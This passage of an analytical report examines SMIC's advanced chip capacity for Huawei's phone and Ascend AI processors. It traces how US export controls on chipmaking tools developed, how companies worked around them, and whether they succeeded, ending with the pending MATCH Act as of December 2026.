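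Huawei does not disclose which process it uses for the 950. N+2 is more likely than N+3, because TechInsights predicted low yields for large AI dies on N+3. This is only an inference, and it would be weaker if the 950 uses smaller dies.

### Wafers per month

The best public estimate of SMIC's capacity comes from Sankar at TD Cowen. In mid-2025 he put it at around 20,000 7nm wafers a month, of which Huawei had bought about 15,000, according to LaPedus. Sankar based this on checks with suppliers, and SMIC has not confirmed it.

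If Huawei had used all 15,000 wafers for phone chips of 140 square millimetres, it would have got 48 to 57 million chips a year at Sankar's yield of 60–70%. If it had used them all for the Ascend 910C instead, it would have got about 2.1 million processors a year, based on Morgan Stanley's figures of 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield. One 910C takes as much of SMIC's capacity as roughly 25 phone chips. These calculations combine estimates from different analysts and are only a rough guide, but they help explain why Huawei's AI chips held back production of the Mate 60 in early 2024.

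Sankar's figure covers 7nm wafers from before the first N+3 phone went on sale. Huawei's demand for N+3 wafers is easier to estimate than SMIC's capacity to make them. Supplying 10 million Kirin 9030s a year would take about 6,200 wafers per month at a yield of 30%, or 2,700 at 70%. Both are well below the 15,000 wafers Huawei was already buying. But if SMIC made room by converting N+2 lines, each N+3 wafer would displace more than one N+2 wafer, because N+3 needs more patterning steps.

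SMIC is at least making phone chips in large numbers. Chu cites data from the research firm IDC showing that Huawei led the Chinese smartphone market in the second quarter of 2026 with a 22.6% share. Huawei's AI chips are harder to supply. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described 7nm capacity at SMIC as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

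SMIC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, and an industry observer quoted by Ma said its factories were running close to full capacity. Both describe the whole company, and much of its business is in older processes, so they are weak evidence of how many 5nm-class chips it makes. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the better-than-expected revenue to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which are different products from Huawei's Kirin and Ascend processors.

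A teardown also can't show which factory a chip came from. It identifies a process by the dimensions of the chip's features, which would be the same at any SMIC plant running N+3. The Kirin 9030 may well have come from the Shanghai lines that the Financial Times described in 2024, but no public evidence connects them.

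## What did US export controls do, and what does the episode show about them?

SMIC and Huawei had already been under American restrictions for years when the Financial Times reported on the Shanghai lines in February 2024. Each rule made advanced chips harder to get but left a way around it.

| Date | Rule | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it | Foreign firms could still make its chips |
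| Since 2019 | ASML has no Dutch licence to sell EUV machines to China | DUV machines |
| May 2020 | Chipmakers anywhere need a licence to make Huawei's chips with American technology | Enforcement inside China |
| December 2020 | SMIC joins the Entity List | Tools not "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10nm or below |
| October 2022 | Washington bars American tools and staff from Chinese plants making the most advanced chips | SMIC's other plants, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers |
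| October 2023 | Washington tightens the tool limits, including on some older DUV machines | Machines already in China |

The May 2020 restriction is a "foreign direct product rule", under which the United States claims control over products made abroad with American technology. TSMC obeyed it. As written, the rule also covers SMIC, because SMIC used American machines to make the Kirin 9000S. But American officials can't inspect a plant in Shanghai unless China agrees, and SMIC, already on the Entity List itself, had less to lose than TSMC.

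An Entity List entry is also weaker than it sounds, because the Commerce Department can license sales to a listed company, as it did for SMIC. McCaul (2024), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the department approved $40 billion in licences for SMIC over six months and denied fewer than 1%. The denial rate is more informative than the dollar total, because SMIC can't have bought anything close to $40 billion of goods, which is about three times its annual revenue even at the record pace of late 2026.

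### How tools for older chips could make newer ones

The October 2022 rules depended heavily on which chips a plant made. But the Taipei Times pointed out in November 2023 that a plant could use most supplies, including ASML's DUV machines, to make both the chips the rules forbade and the simpler ones they allowed.

Patel and colleagues argued that most of the deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement machines a factory needs for 7nm, or even 5nm, are also plausible purchases for a 28nm line. They accused SMIC of buying tools "for 28nm" and using them for 7nm. They published no documents to prove the accusation, but their technical point is sound. Multi-patterning strengthens it by shifting work from the scanner to these machines.

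A lack of suitable scanners did not prevent 7nm production either. TSMC had used ASML's NXT:1980i to produce more than 100,000 7nm wafers a month. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML could still sell that series to China and service it in September 2023.

SMIC also had time to stock up. American firms had to comply from October 2022, but Washington needed months to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, and ASML could ship advanced DUV machines until the end of 2023. Chinese factories therefore had almost fifteen months to buy them, which fits the Financial Times's account of lines containing ASML machines from 2023. Some American equipment may have reached SMIC illegally. By late 2023 the Justice Department was investigating whether Applied Materials had sent it hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment through South Korea without proper licences.

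SMIC used American machines to make Huawei's 7nm chip, according to a March 2024 report. It had got them before the October 2022 ban, so the ban came too late to stop that chip. But Koc and Hawkins took SMIC's use of the machines as a sign that China still couldn't fully replace foreign equipment. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura had a narrower and less sophisticated range of tools, and China's top lithography company was a few generations behind ASML.

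SMIC also needed people to keep its foreign machines running. After October 2022, Applied Materials and Lam Research began pulling staff out of China, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, which annoyed competing American companies.

### SMIC South and the question of lawbreaking

In late 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to SMIC's American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, the company's most advanced plant. Reuters reported this on 21 February 2024 in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. The department sent the letters in response to the Mate 60 Pro, before the Financial Times published its story about 5nm lines.

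Many companies had already stopped selling to SMIC South, but not Entegris, a Massachusetts maker of filters, gases and chemicals for chip factories. The letters halted millions of dollars' worth of its shipments. Entegris said it had held a valid export licence and stopped shipping when it received the letters, and Reuters found no evidence that it had broken any law. So for about a year after the October 2022 rules, SMIC's most advanced plant was still buying American materials legally. Factories constantly use up filters and chemicals, so losing a supplier can hurt more than one would expect from the dollar value of its shipments. But N+3 reached the market two years later, so SMIC must have had enough stock or found other suppliers.

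On 4 November 2024 McCaul wrote to Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, that SMIC was probably breaking American law. He called SMIC South's production of 7nm chips "a smoking gun", because it would have lacked the American tools and parts it needed to make chips if everyone had followed the licence terms.

That inference is weaker than he made it sound, because SMIC South could have used machines from before the ban and materials from licensed suppliers such as Entegris. The 2020 rule on Huawei gives a better argument. If Commerce never licensed SMIC to make chips for Huawei, and nothing suggests that it did, then making the Kirin 9000S broke that rule wherever the machines came from.

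McCaul's argument about the design of the controls was better supported. Only SMIC South faced a presumption that Commerce would refuse a licence. A wafer bridge, a link for moving wafers between buildings, connects it to another SMIC plant that did not. Commerce could refuse a machine to SMIC South but approve the same machine for the plant next door, where it could still process SMIC South's wafers. McCaul's claim about the bridge came from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Patel's work, so his letter doesn't independently confirm it.

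He asked Commerce to check immediately how every SMIC plant was using American goods. He wanted all of SMIC's existing licences paused if China would not accept a full audit.

### From single plants to the whole country

The last big update to the controls came in December 2024, a month after McCaul's letter. Commerce restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tool, added 140 organisations to the Entity List and limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend processors. It also claimed control over more foreign-made tools, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that mattered most.

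ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in June 2026 that Washington had not substantively updated the tool controls since December 2024. In 2025 the government restricted chip-design software for China much more broadly, but it dropped those restrictions within two months in a trade deal that also involved rare earths, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei still can't buy that software, and it has shipped several generations of phone chips without it.

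In April 2026 Commerce again used letters to restrict exports, this time to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The Standard reported that Commerce told several toolmakers, reportedly including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to halt certain shipments to two plants. Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, was preparing a 7nm process at one of them, Fab 6 in Shanghai, which its website listed as a 28nm and 22nm facility. The other, known as 8a, was believed to be under construction. Huali planned to start with a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Huawei intended to move some AI chip production from SMIC to Huali.

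Letters like these take effect quickly because Commerce doesn't have to write a public rule. Under the Trump administration, such letters haven't always become regulations, and according to ChinaTalk there was still no substantive new rule on tools in June. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries.

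Hua Hong shows a second weakness of controls on single plants. Officials can block machines, but companies can still share knowledge of how to use them. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Neither company has confirmed the deal, but the claim about government direction is plausible because SMIC would have little commercial reason to give its best processes to a domestic rival. The Standard describes help from a different source, the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, which has supported Huali's 7nm research since 2025. The two accounts could both be true, and either way, a ban on sales to SMIC South would not stop another plant from running SMIC's process.

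Congress has tried to deal with this by covering companies, and for some tools the whole country. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as senators introduced it on 13 April, contains four main provisions:

- No one could sell immersion DUV scanners to China, except to existing plants with foreign owners.
- No one could supply or service controlled tools at any plant belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even if the plant makes only old kinds of chip.
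- The same limits would apply to any company with a joint venture or technology-transfer agreement with one of those firms, which would catch licensing like SMIC's.
- Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, Washington would claim control over their tools if they contained any American content at all.

Of the bill's provisions, the one on servicing would most affect machines already in China. American firms can't service tools in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

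As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that negotiators relaxed a clause on one type of etching tool but kept the limits on immersion scanners. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the negotiated version would let ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission. The original text also required licences, but with a policy of refusing them. If the negotiators dropped that policy, the effect would depend on the Commerce Department, which McCaul had complained was too generous with licences.

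Congressional leaders want a final vote before the holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). If the bill became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. The April text also allowed one extension of up to 90 days. Chinese factories would have months to buy scanners, as they did in 2023.

The Dutch government and the EU's trade commissioner have objected to the bill. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

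### Did the controls work?

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2023 that it was "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. Jan-Peter Kleinhaus of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung said at the time that "the genie is out of the bottle," according to the Taipei Times. SMIC had already passed the level at which Washington meant to stop it, and it has since advanced from N+2 to N+3 under tighter rules.

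The best argument for this view may be that American rules, by cutting Huawei off from TSMC, gave SMIC work it had little chance of winning otherwise. A chipmaker with a poor yield rarely has a large customer that can't leave. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to go first on each new SMIC process and help it reach a good yield, as Apple does for TSMC. Krish Sankar estimated that by mid-2025 Huawei was buying about three-quarters of SMIC's 7nm wafers.

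The opposite view is that the controls raised costs, limited volume and kept SMIC well behind. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, made the argument about volume in 2023, and Peter Wennink of ASML made it a few months later. Both sides made forecasts that we can now check.

| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC could easily reach 30,000 7nm wafers a month | Patel and colleagues | About 20,000 in mid-2025, on Sankar's estimate |
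| A "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, on a process that could exceed 130 million transistors per mm² | Patel and colleagues | N+3 in late 2025, at 113.4 million |
| No production at scale | Raimondo | Enough phone chips for Huawei to lead the Chinese market, but too few AI chips |
| No commercially meaningful volume without EUV | Wennink | Same as above for 7nm; unknown for N+3 |

Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that SMIC would keep advancing, but they expected it to move faster than it did. They predicted a 5nm chip only "if nothing changes with current restrictions", and the restrictions began to change a month later. SMIC's slower progress could mean that they overestimated the company or that the later controls slowed it down. Raimondo and Wennink were wrong about phone chips, at least at 7nm, but have been closer to right about large AI chips, which need far more defect-free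 silicon.

SMIC's lag behind TSMC is probably the fairest single measure of the controls' effect. SMIC's N+2 process, which became public in 2023, had roughly the density of TSMC's 7nm process from 2018. N+3 followed in 2025 with roughly the density of TSMC's N6, which entered production in 2020. The gap was about five years both times, so SMIC has kept pace but not caught up. Comparing density alone understates SMIC's lag because it leaves out speed, power use and yield.

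Ahmad and Wagner similarly conclude that controls raised the cost of advanced chips without freezing progress, and that China "is not closing the gap" with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Ahmad had co-written a 2023 assessment that called the controls a failure. The 2026 forecast is more cautious, though SMIC still advances in it. After a slow and costly step to the density of TSMC's 5nm, SMIC might reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre with a further generation that moves some wiring to the back of the wafer, at a much higher cost than the industry's leaders pay.

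Most of the visible damage to SMIC comes from the EUV ban, the oldest and simplest of the tool controls. The ban is why SMIC uses quadruple patterning and extra masks, and it explains much of the yield problem. There is less evidence that the plant-by-plant rules had an effect. They may have reduced SMIC's capacity, but nobody outside SMIC knows how many machines it wanted and couldn't get.

People who disagree about whether the controls worked can still want the same policy. Patel and colleagues thought the controls had failed and recommended much stricter ones, beginning with immersion scanners and the servicing of existing machines. Restrictions on both are now the core of the MATCH Act, whose sponsors call export controls on chipmaking equipment one of America's most effective defences.

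The case for cutting off servicing is that scanners need constant maintenance. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all of the restricted tools could be inoperable within a year, but ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese, and SMIC could hire them. Parts would be harder to get. DUV scanners use up their lasers, which come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether those firms could keep supplying them. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might supply them instead, but China has no comparable substitute for the scanner itself. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026), cites an estimate that about 350 advanced lithography machines are at stake.

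ASML draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking and so defeat its purpose, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so. China accounts for about 20% of its sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. Still, the argument has some merit, because a Chinese toolmaker gains customers when ASML has to leave. But Chinese firms were already trying to replace foreign machines when ASML could still sell and service most of its DUV range, so a blockade would accelerate that effort rather than start it.
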